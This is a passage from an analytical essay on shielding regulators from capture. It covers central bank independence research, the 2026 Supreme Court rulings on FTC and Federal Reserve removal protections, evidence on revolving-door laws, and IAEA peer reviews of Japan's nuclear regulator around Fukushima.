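Later researchers could study changes in the law. Davide Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, coded central bank reforms in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Because the reforms are dated, researchers can compare each country before and after a reform, which controls for national attitudes that stay constant. Romelli also found that reforms were associated with outside influences, such as a loan from the International Monetary Fund or reforms in neighbouring countries. A reform adopted under outside pressure is less likely to merely reflect domestic dislike of inflation, although a loan programme usually brings other anti-inflation measures too.

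In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez used a similar dataset of their own for 118 developing countries and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation there too. Earlier studies had found weaker results. The association was stronger in more democratic countries, where a government probably finds it harder to ignore its own laws.

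Other studies measure political pressure directly. Carola Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for signs that politicians were pressing them. The pressure was almost always for looser policy and was associated with higher inflation. Some of the banks that came under pressure had strong legal independence.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2024) used archives to compile a record of personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Most contacts were routine, so he identified pressure using one well-documented episode, Nixon's campaign to get Fed chair Arthur Burns to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would eventually raise prices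 by about 7 or 8% without increasing output.

The estimate depends heavily on a single episode, and the inflation of the 1970s had several other causes. But the episode shows a limit of protected terms. Burns had a 14-year term as a governor, and Nixon could not lawfully have dismissed him over interest rates. Protection from removal still leaves presidents free to persuade officials in private, attack them in public and choose compliant successors.

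Legal independence for central banks probably lowers inflation somewhat, most clearly where governments respect their own laws. The evidence does not show how much of this effect comes from secure tenure, because the indexes of independence combine terms and dismissal rules with other protections, such as limits on lending to the government. It is also uncertain whether the benefit extends to nuclear or drug regulators, whose failures are harder for the public to see.

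### The end of for-cause protection at the FTC

For 91 years, American law on protected terms rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's for-cause removal rule. The Court reasoned that the commission did partly legislative and partly judicial work and exercised no executive power.

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the old chair resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March he dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or misconduct but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

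Trump was by then one Senate confirmation away from a Republican majority, so he did not need to dismiss anyone to control the commission. The dismissals removed the opposing minority, which Barkow values because its members can alert Congress and the public.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution places executive power in one president, who needs help to exercise it and must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. He argued that voters then know to blame the president when officials govern badly, and can vote him out at the next election.

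On this view, the FTC clearly exercises executive power. Under some 80 statutes, it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. Roberts added that insulating an agency from the president often just gives Congress more control over it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that accountability is one of several constitutional values, including stability and impartial administration, and that Congress and the president have traditionally settled the balance between them. She also disputed that the FTC was beyond presidential control. Presidents choose its chair, influence its budget and can dismiss members who neglect their duties, and its priorities have shifted from one administration to the next.

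The dissent also explained how the other rules depend on protection from removal. Without it, a president can evade a limit on seats per party by dismissing everyone from the other party. The president can also end fixed terms early, and could dismiss every member of a commission except its chair.

Devins and Lewis's findings support Sotomayor's factual point, but they also make the loss of for-cause protection look smaller, because it only delayed presidential control. The minority seats are the greater loss. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that a president can now dismiss the opposing party's commissioners and leave their seats empty.

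### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve Board. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, after another official accused her of having committed mortgage fraud before joining the board, which she denies. It was the first such attempt in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Her term runs until 2038.

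The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause and that courts cannot review his decision. Roberts, again writing for the majority, answered that this would in effect let the president remove a protected official at will. He declined to define "cause" fully, but set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The question is whether the stated reason implies that the governor is unfit or is only a way to get a more agreeable replacement.

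Cook won on narrower grounds, because Trump had not followed the required procedure. Before dismissing a governor, a president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond and set a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the exchange may be entirely in writing.

The Court also held that judges may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. The government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the case ended. A president could then dismiss a governor on a weak pretext, even if he expected to lose in court years later. Slaughter had no such protection and was off the commission while the courts considered her case.

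The majority relied on history to explain why the Constitution permits removal protection at the Federal Reserve but not at the FTC. The directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered only to private stockholders. From 1816, the president appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The founders' generation had thus kept monetary policy outside the president's control, and the majority regarded the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition.

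Justices on both sides of Slaughter's case found this distinction hard to defend. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble the early banks to keep its exemption. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, which looks more like the FTC's work than the First Bank's. One question still open, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), is how much executive power protected governors may exercise.

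The exception therefore depends on historical precedent rather than on the risk that an institution will drift from its mission. A nuclear regulator may face equally strong pressure to put short-term gains first, but it has no precedent like the bank of 1791. The rulings bind only American institutions, so other countries and treaty organisations can still protect their officials from removal.

### After the rulings

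The effects spread beyond the FTC within a day. In December 2025 an appeals court had ruled that the president could dismiss members of the National Labor Relations Board and of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge from a former member of the Merit Systems board, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The rules that protect regulators of energy markets, consumer products and nuclear power from removal are now similarly vulnerable. Trump had already dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025.

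Cook's position is also unsettled. The ruling left Trump free to try again to remove her with proper notice, and the lower courts have not yet examined the facts. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that Trump responded by promising "appropriate action immediately".

Another law firm, Paul Weiss, expects litigation over which other agencies the rule covers and whether their past decisions remain valid. The Court also left open how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officials and career staff. If they lose protection too, a president could remove the inspectors and engineers who do a guardian body's daily work.

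Congress still has ways to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission can act. A supermajority rule would let the minority party block action on a commission divided three to two.

Whether such a rule worked would depend on how it set the number of votes required. A president might have three allies and two opponents on a five-seat commission. If the rule requires three-quarters of sitting members, the president can dismiss the two opponents, and the three allies can then pass anything they agree on. If it requires four votes however many members are sitting, the allies can't pass anything until the president fills another seat, and the Senate can refuse a nominee who belongs to the other party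 in name only.

Even the stronger version mainly prevents action. It would stop a captured commission from repealing a safety rule, but it would also let a president paralyse a strict commission by dismissing two members. Since leniency is the usual form of drift, a guardian body needs some duties that continue without a vote, such as carrying out scheduled inspections and enforcing existing safety limits. Jamison (2026) suggests in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* that rules nobody can alter for a set period could partly replace protection for the people who administer them. He is concerned with investors who need predictable regulation, but a safety limit could be fixed in the same way.

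These substitutes need a Congress willing to enact them, probably over a president's veto. Neal Devins has become more sceptical of legal design since his study with Lewis. In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (2026), he argues that political give-and-take matters more than an agency's statute or the Court's doctrine on removal. He attributes much of the presidency's gain to a change in Congress, where power has moved to party leaders from committees that often worked across party lines. On that account, a for-cause clause was most useful when legislators of both parties were willing to defend the official it covered.

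## Cooling-off periods and rules on outside jobs

Commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss still have to leave when their terms end, and most then need another job. The firms they used to oversee are often the employers that would pay most for their knowledge, and Barkow counts the prospect of such jobs among the main routes to capture. Cooling-off periods delay these moves, or at least delay contact with the old agency. Similar rules keep officials who come from industry away from cases that involve their former employers.

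### Two accounts of what a future job does

According to the capture account, officials go easy on firms that might hire them later. The rival account, which economists call the schooling hypothesis, is that if employers hire people who know the rules and can win cases, ambitious officials will enforce hard to show those skills.

One inequality covers both accounts. Suppose that leniency towards a firm changes an official's chance of a job there by Δp. The job is worth V, the official must wait b years for it, and r is the yearly discount rate. Somebody detects the leniency with probability d, and the penalty is then P. Leniency pays when

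Δp × V / (1 + r)ᵇ > d × P

On the schooling account Δp is negative, so leniency never pays, and a ban only weakens a reason to be strict.

Suppose that leniency raises an official's chance of getting an outside job by 20 percentage points, and that the job is worth $1 million more over a career than the alternative. The expected reward for leniency is then $200,000. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty in lost salary, pension and reputation is $1.5 million, the expected penalty is $150,000. At a discount rate of 5%, a one-year ban on taking the job lowers the expected reward to about $190,500, and a two-year ban lowers it to about $181,400. The ban would have to last about six years to bring the expected reward below the expected penalty. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected penalty to $300,000, which is more than the expected reward even without a ban.

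This assumes that the job keeps its value during the wait, which is reasonable if the employer is hiring for skill. Contacts lose value faster, because former colleagues leave. If the job lost 30% of its value in the first year, a one-year ban would cut the expected reward to about $133,000, which alone would deter leniency.

*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research attributes the value of former insiders to their personal connections. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) favours knowledge as the explanation. It examines the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions and finds that firms won more government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. A short cooling-off period should achieve more where employers pay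 for connections than where they pay for knowledge.

### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

Each account has evidence from a different profession. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), whose work Fisman and colleagues summarise, found that patent examiners were more lenient towards applications from firms that later employed them. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that the more aggressive trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were more likely to find private jobs. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which apparently describes an early draft of that study, reported that job prospects led the lawyers to step up their enforcement.

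Both results may be right. A patent examiner decides an application from one company, which gains directly if the examiner grants it. An SEC lawyer often moves to a law firm that defends clients against the agency. That firm gains little from one lenient decision, but a good deal from hiring someone who knows how the SEC builds a case. Evidence from bank supervision also gives the capture account little support, since *Inconsistent Regulators* found that revolving doors did not explain why state examiners were lenient.

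Studies of this kind share a weakness, because they identify job-seekers only after they have left. An examiner who sincerely thinks patents should be easy to get will grant more of them, and may also suit a company that files many. The company could then hire the examiner because of those views, without either having done the other a favour.

### Staff who keep their pay below a threshold

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, avoided this problem by studying officials who were still in office. For one year after senior federal employees leave, US law forbids them to contact their former agency on behalf of others on any matter, or to represent or advise foreign entities. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. The law still allows a former official to join a regulated firm the day after leaving, advise its staff behind the scenes, and meet members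 of Congress about the old agency's business.

Employees are senior under the law if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Those who earn even slightly less are exempt from the one-year ban, although other restrictions apply to everyone. Employees who want to keep outside options open therefore have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained about 22 million yearly pay records covering the federal civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of salaries outside the region around the threshold, then compared the curve with the number of staff in that region. They allowed for the clusters that form naturally at the top of each pay grade. In 33 of 166 agencies, significantly more staff than expected earned just under the threshold. When they repeated the test with a false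 threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster.

As staff approached the real threshold, they received fewer promotions and smaller raises. Bonuses don't count towards the threshold, and the chance of receiving one did not fall. Among staff who later left government, those who had stayed just below the threshold were more than twice as likely as others to become lobbyists.

On average, employees at the margin gave up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. Across the 33 agencies, 49% of staff whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold responded in this way. Only 4.3% of the staff whom the researchers could track at these agencies ever earned within $5,000 below the threshold. Estimates for single agencies are very imprecise. The estimate for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is 18.7%, with a standard error of about 47 percentage points.

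There is also evidence of this clustering among congressional staff. A 2007 law imposed a one-year lobbying ban on former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff keep their pay below that threshold. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman's study of the same law found that fewer of the staff it covered became lobbyists, while demand rose for those it did not cover.

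The 33 agencies tend to have more freedom from politicians than the others. More of them can write rules without White House review, bring their own lawsuits and manage their own budgets. Kalmenovitz and colleagues do not claim that independence causes the clustering, but the pattern suggests a risk in combining devices. Protection from the principal may make officials more valuable to industry, because a firm gains more from influencing someone who can decide alone.

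### The SEC before and after its exemption

From 2003 the SEC's staff were exempt from the one-year ban. According to Project On Government Oversight's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*, the argument for the exemption was that the ban made it hard to recruit talented people from industry. The agency's inspector general criticised the exemption in 2011, and in 2013 the SEC said it no longer had undue difficulty finding qualified staff. The exemption ended in April 2014.

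Salaries at the SEC did not cluster unusually below the pay threshold from 2003 to 2013, but they clearly did from 2014 to 2021. The threshold existed throughout both periods, so the ban is the most likely cause of the change.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then looked at enforcement by 609 SEC lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, lawyers above and below the threshold filed cases about equally often. Afterwards, those above became about 35 percentage points more likely than those below to file any enforcement action in a given year, a large difference given that the average likelihood was about a third. Most of the difference came from contested cases, which take more work than settlements. This supports the capture account, because the ban had made outside jobs less valuable to the lawyers above the threshold.

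Two features of the data weaken this conclusion. The share of these lawyers who earned just below the threshold rose from 64% before the change to 94% after it, and the few who remained above may have been people who never planned to leave and would have enforced hard anyway. In the simplest estimate, lawyers below the threshold became 40 percentage points less likely to file a case, while those above barely changed. This difference can be attributed to the ban only if enforcement by those above would otherwise have fallen as well.

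The paper also reports that the 33 agencies had 15% fewer paperwork rules than other agencies. This evidence is much weaker because the comparison has no controls and the agencies do very different work.

### A longer ban against better detection

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to model three policy changes. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7% and labour supply by 0.18%. Doubling the drawbacks of leniency for officials would reduce leniency by 50% and labour supply by 4.1%. In their plain-language summary, they describe this third change as officials being twice as likely to be caught.

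The ban has little effect in the model because it removes only one year from what may be a long second career. For someone with 25 working years left, that is about 4% of the outside job's value. Staff can avoid even that loss by holding down their pay, and a longer ban gives them more reason to do so.

The 50% figure comes largely from the model's assumed cost function. If leniency of amount l brings the official a benefit of B × l and a cost of ½γl², the best choice is l = B/γ, so doubling γ halves leniency regardless of the payroll data. If the cost rose with the cube of leniency instead of the square, doubling γ would reduce leniency by only 29%. That assumption would also shrink the effect of a longer ban, so better detection would still have a much larger effect, but nobody has measured how much larger.

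The predicted fall in labour supply also depends on an assumption about how strongly recruitment responds to lifetime pay. The agency may be no worse off without some of these recruits, since in the model they are deterred because they could no longer trade leniency for a better job.

The paper's estimates also changed considerably between drafts. The April 2023 figures come from Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a conference summary, and the July figures come from a draft that Kalmenovitz and colleagues circulated. The figures used above are from the October 2023 version, the latest of the three.

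| Draft | Agencies with clustering | Staff who respond | Pay they give up | Fewer rules than other agencies | Effect of abolishing the ban on leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% | 51% | almost 3% more |
| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15% | 51% | 1.3% more |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49% | 7.4% | 15% | 1.7% more |

The estimated effect of doubling the ban also fell, from 2% in the April draft to 0.5% in the October draft, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues put it at 2.7% in another early version. Every draft shows the clustering and a small effect from a longer ban, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

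### Forty states with revolving-door laws

Massachusetts restricted its former officials in 1962, and 39 other states had followed by the end of 2025, so researchers can compare early and late adopters.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 to test whether these laws made utility commissioners tougher on power companies. Prices for industrial customers were 5 to 9% lower in the first four years after a law, and then the effect disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers did not change significantly in any year. The temporary effect is uncertain because, with three kinds of price tested over several years, one or two such results could arise by chance.

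If the effect was real, power companies may have found other ways to influence commissioners, or rising costs may have forced prices back up. Law and Long also suggest that industrial customers gained because the laws did not stop them from hiring former regulators. A ban aimed at one industry can leave officials just as open to influence from another group with a stake in their decisions.

Law and Long also traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those legally barred from working on their old cases had served about 3.2 years less than the others, and the average for the whole group was 6.6 years. They were also much less likely to move to the private sector. Law and Long infer that commissions lose experience as a result, but the sample is small and they did not measure the quality of the commissioners' work.

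Legislators did the opposite and stayed longer. Using elections from 1968 to 2022, Fisman and colleagues found that a revolving-door law made incumbents 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election, from a base of 78%. The form of the rule may explain the difference. A ban on working on old cases covers more cases with each year in office, which gives officials a reason to leave early. A fixed wait before lobbying is the same length whenever a legislator leaves, so it only makes leaving less attractive.

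The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year by 3.9 points, or 64%. But the number of new candidates per race also fell, from 0.92 to about 0.78, and the chance that a candidate ran unopposed rose by 9.4 points from 31%. The drop in candidates was largest among independents and moderates. Fisman and colleagues suggest that people with strong political convictions run for office regardless of their later job prospects, whereas others weigh it against a private career. Their results on candidates' education were mixed. An Italian study they cite found that restrictions raised candidates' education levels, but the restricted jobs there were in state-owned companies and the bureaucracy, which may attract politicians with few other prospects.

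Findings about elected legislators are an imperfect guide to how appointed regulators behave. Fisman and colleagues also describe a closer case, Giulia Brancaccio and Karam Kang's study of officials who help issue municipal bonds. After states restricted the jobs these officials could take later, the bonds became simpler, which is consistent with less influence by the banks that underwrite them.

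On this evidence, a cooling-off period reliably delays officials' use of their contacts after they leave, and sometimes improves their decisions in office. It also reduces the number of people willing to serve, or shortens their service. That is a minor drawback where many people could do the job, but a serious one in a field with few experts, such as advanced AI.

### Officials who come from the industry

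Rules on entry usually require recusal, which means staying out of particular cases. In the US executive branch, new officials generally stay out of matters that involve an employer they left within the past year.

A complete ban on recruits from industry would do much more harm. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) reconstructed the careers of senior federal regulators from college onwards. Those who had moved between government and business enforced more strictly than their colleagues, issued more regulation and managed more complex rules. Experience in industry may not be the cause, since agencies may give such people the hardest posts. But the result is still evidence against the idea that former industry employees are generally lenient towards industry.

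This study and the one on salary thresholds share an author, Kalmenovitz, but their findings seem to conflict. Both can be true if knowing an industry makes people stricter on average, while hoping for a particular job makes the same people somewhat more lenient than they would otherwise be.

Recusal causes problems when one company trains most of the experts. Suppose an agency has 20 specialists, 12 of whom used to work for the same large firm, and half of its 100 cases involve that firm. The other eight specialists must handle the firm's 50 cases, or more than six each, while the 12 share the remaining 50 at about four each. The most important firm therefore gets the most overworked reviewers, who also know it least well. Limiting recusal to a year reduces these problems, but it doesn't change an outlook that someone absorbed over a decade in the industry, which Kwak calls cultural capture.

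### Permission with conditions

A blanket ban treats strict and lenient officials the same way. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that restrictions should vary with the agency an official leaves and the role they take up. Theoretical models by Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant, cited by Law and Long, also support allowing some movement between the public and private sectors. In these models, contact between the sectors has value, and restrictions can discourage regulators from learning about the industry they oversee.

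One refinement makes permission depend on the official's record. In the earlier example, suppose that a faithful official has a 30% chance of the $1 million job and a lenient one has a 50% chance. A two-year ban reduces the reward for leniency by about $18,600, but it also costs the faithful official about $27,900. Suppose instead that a reviewer refuses permission to anyone found to have favoured the new employer. With the same 10% chance of detection, a lenient official loses a tenth of an expected $500,000, or $50,000, on top of the existing penalty. This deters leniency more than the ban does, and because a faithful official loses nothing, it should discourage fewer recruits.

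The advantage depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer also mistakenly refuses 10% of faithful officials, faithful officials as a group lose $30,000 on average, and the rule's net deterrent effect shrinks to $20,000. The rule then performs about as well as the two-year ban, but with more paperwork and room for favouritism.

The reviewer also needs to be outside the agency. Incerti (2025) found that Japanese ministries themselves direct benefits to firms in ways that protect their civil servants' later careers. A ministry that does this has no reason to refuse its own staff permission to join those firms. Even an honest outsider will struggle to recognise leniency from files the departing official wrote, so the most useful evidence would be a second opinion on the same firm from an examiner who has no prospect of working there.

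## External peer review and second examiners

An examiner with no stake in a firm can give a second opinion on how a guardian body treated it. Rechecking individual cases can catch a lenient decision, but the examiner may never ask why the guardian keeps making decisions like it. Outsiders can also review the guardian as an organisation, including its legal powers, staff and procedures. This kind of review may reveal that a regulator lacks specialists or answers to the wrong ministry, though it will rarely catch a single lenient decision.

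### How the IAEA reviews a nuclear regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, began offering national regulators its Integrated Regulatory Review Service in 2006. A government has to request the review, and it agrees the scope in advance. The regulator then assesses itself against the IAEA's standards and sends the results with supporting documents. The IAEA assembles a team of senior regulators from other countries, who read the documents, interview staff and watch an inspection.

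The team makes recommendations where practice falls short of the standards, offers milder suggestions, and notes good practices for others to copy. Governments usually publish the report. A follow-up mission can check what the host has done since, but the host must request that too. A host that ignores the findings faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The IAEA calls the service a "mutual learning mechanism" and not an audit.

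Japan had its review in 2007. Five experts visited its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in February to identify the main issues. Ten outside experts from nine countries then visited for six days in June. Japan limited the scope to nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection, but NISA asked the team to cover its public information work.

### What the reviewers told Japan in 2007

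NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. It sat within the ministry's energy agency, which planned the national energy supply, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. The IAEA's standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology.

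The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) concluded that NISA met this requirement, noting that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. It suggested only that legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future.

The reviewers recorded other facts that should have made them doubt this. The minister signed the reactor licences. Many of NISA's staff were career ministry officials who were expected to stay about three years and could then move to other departments of the ministry. The reviewers treated this rotation as a threat to NISA's expertise, but did not ask whether officials would resist a ministry that controlled their next post.

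The reviewers were more worried that NISA was overbearing towards the power companies. They had the impression that it overruled operators instead of listening to them, and one of their five priorities was a franker relationship with industry, based on mutual respect. The five priorities did not include NISA's independence or its approach to severe accidents.

Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, because it considered prevention sufficient. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily, at NISA's strong request. The reviewers only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. They were firmer about learning from accidents abroad, which had usually led to no countermeasures in Japan, and recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make companies learn from foreign plants.

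In 2007, an IAEA team asked Japan to clarify how NISA shared its duties with another safety body, but accepted that NISA was independent of the ministry. The IAEA (2011) stressed that regulatory systems must preserve both independence and clear roles only after the Fukushima accident. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) therefore gives the 2007 team too much credit when it claims that the IAEA gave Japan the same advice on regulatory independence in both years.

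### Fukushima and the successor body

Japan made limited use of even this mild review. It did not request a follow-up mission before the accident. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team, told reporters that the 2007 mission had raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them, according to Claims Journal (2016).

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The ground at its four lowest reactors was 10 metres above sea level, and the official design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had raised its own estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. An IAEA team (2011) that investigated found that NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, had never reviewed that estimate or the protective measures that followed. Regulators and companies had been told in 2006 to consider tsunamis,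 but the guidance contained no concrete criteria. NISA had asked all plants to reassess the hazard, but the company still had no results.

A better response to the 2007 review might not have prevented the accident, because organisational reviewers do not recalculate flood heights for each plant. But binding rules on severe accidents could have led companies to protect their backup power from flooding, and a follow-up mission would have given outsiders another chance to ask for such rules. The review failed partly because the reviewers underrated serious weaknesses and partly because the government neglected problems they did identify.

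In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was outside the ministry. An IAEA mission in January 2016 covered much more than the 2007 mission, including research reactors, fuel facilities, radioactive waste and emergency preparedness. The IAEA (2016) reported that the new body had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence.

Inspections were still a problem. Philippe Jamet, who led the mission and had given the closing remarks in 2007 as an IAEA official, now called Japan's inspection framework "very complex and very rigid" and argued that inspectors should be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time. The authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism. Japan amended its inspection law in 2017, received a follow-up mission in January 2020 and began using a new inspection system that April.

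Criticism of inspections led to nothing after 2007 but to a new law after 2016, even though the reviewers had no more power the second time. The more likely explanation is that the new regulator wanted to change and the public had seen what a weak regulator could allow.

### Compulsory reviews and public lists

Some governments have removed the host's freedom to avoid a review, and one international body has added a penalty for doing badly.

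| Review | Who triggers it | Who reviews | What they examine | Is the result public? | What happens if the host ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA review of a nuclear regulator | The host government | Senior regulators from other countries | Documents, interviews and agreed site visits | Usually | Nothing, apart from embarrassment |
| European Union review of a nuclear regulator | EU law, at least every ten years | An international team the host invites, usually through the IAEA | The same | Usually; the host must report the outcome to other members | Pressure from other members and the European Commission |
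| Financial Action Task Force evaluation | A common timetable | Officials from other countries and the Task Force's staff | Laws, statistics and interviews | Yes | Possible public listing |

The European Union adopted its nuclear safety rules in 2009 and strengthened them in 2014, after the Fukushima accident. Besides the review of each regulator every ten years, members must examine one technical topic together at least every six years. They chose reactor ageing for 2017 and fire protection for 2023. A team from each country assesses that country's plants, the other members question the assessment, and the results are public.

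These rules would have dealt with one part of the Japanese failure, because they stop a government from postponing its next review indefinitely. They do not stop reviewers from writing a lenient report. The requirement to hold reviews is also clearer than any requirement to adopt particular recommendations, so a government that wants to avoid change can still meet the timetable and change little.

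The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has its members evaluate one another's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to correct them, and if it makes too little progress, the Task Force can put it on one of two public lists. Countries on the milder "grey list" agree to a plan with deadlines. The Task Force asks other governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on the "black list".

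Julia Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that public listing led international banks to move resources away from the listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. The Task Force cannot fine anyone; the financial pressure comes from banks, which regard a listed country as a riskier place to do business.

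Her main outcome measure is legislation, which is easier to produce than enforcement. A government that needs foreign capital can pass a law to get off the list and then barely enforce it. The mechanism also depends on an outside party that cares about the verdict and can act on it. A poor review of a nuclear regulator has no such automatic effect on lenders, although insurers or electricity buyers could in principle apply the same pressure.

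A penalty also gives the host country a stronger reason to lobby the reviewers. If a harsh finding can cut off a country's access to credit, its diplomats will contest its wording, and reviewers who expect their own countries to be reviewed later may give in.

### Whether peers go easy on peers

Even if reviewers face no penalty for criticism, it is reasonable to worry that they will go easy on regulators who may later review them. Senior regulators meet often. André-Claude Lacoste, who led the 2007 mission to Japan, headed the French nuclear regulator, which had hosted the first full review of this kind the year before. The IAEA also depends on governments to invite it.

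The finding on NISA's independence fits this worry but doesn't prove it. The reviewers may have sincerely believed that the legal duty to put safety first was enough. They also criticised NISA's training, its handling of minor incidents and its treatment of the companies. A team that wanted only to please its host could have left these criticisms out.

Better evidence comes from the United Nations, where member states publicly review one another's human rights records. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but also more likely to accept criticism from a partner than substantively identical criticism from a state with weaker ties to them. Excluding friendly reviewers would therefore make reports harsher and perhaps less effective. A mixed team seems preferable, with some members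 the host trusts and others whose agencies it will never review.

Reviews of nuclear regulators do not provide a clean test of reviewers' leniency, because two independent teams do not normally examine the same regulator at the same time. Banking comes much closer to providing one.

### Examiners who recheck individual cases

Japan also had a second examiner, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body that rechecked NISA's work on each reactor licence before the minister decided. But it worked from documents that NISA submitted, and the 2007 reviewers recorded that no conflicting positions had emerged so far. Such consistent agreement may mean that the first examiner's work is excellent, or that both examiners share the same assumptions. For a similar purpose, the United States has a standing advisory committee on reactor safety, and some AI companies now use outside evaluators.

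American bank supervision provides the best measurement of how far two examiners differ. To spare banks two examinations in the same year, legislators passed a 1994 law that led federal and state supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the ratings each bank received from federal and state supervisors between 1996 and 2010.

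Examiners rate a bank from 1 to 5, with 1 the soundest, on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can block mergers and new branches. Only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2 take part in the rotation.

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. In the raw counts, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6. Among downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. The gap was largest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

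Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns under federal examiners, though they did not lend noticeably less. Some figures began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination, so banks were partly preparing for the stricter examiners. That preparation would make the two sets of ratings more alike, so the true difference in strictness is probably larger than the gap between the ratings.

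State examiners then reversed about 70% of the change. The average rating worsened by 0.07 of a point after an initial federal examination, but after the next state examination it was only 0.02 worse than at the start. Over many rotations, the average rating followed a sawtooth pattern.

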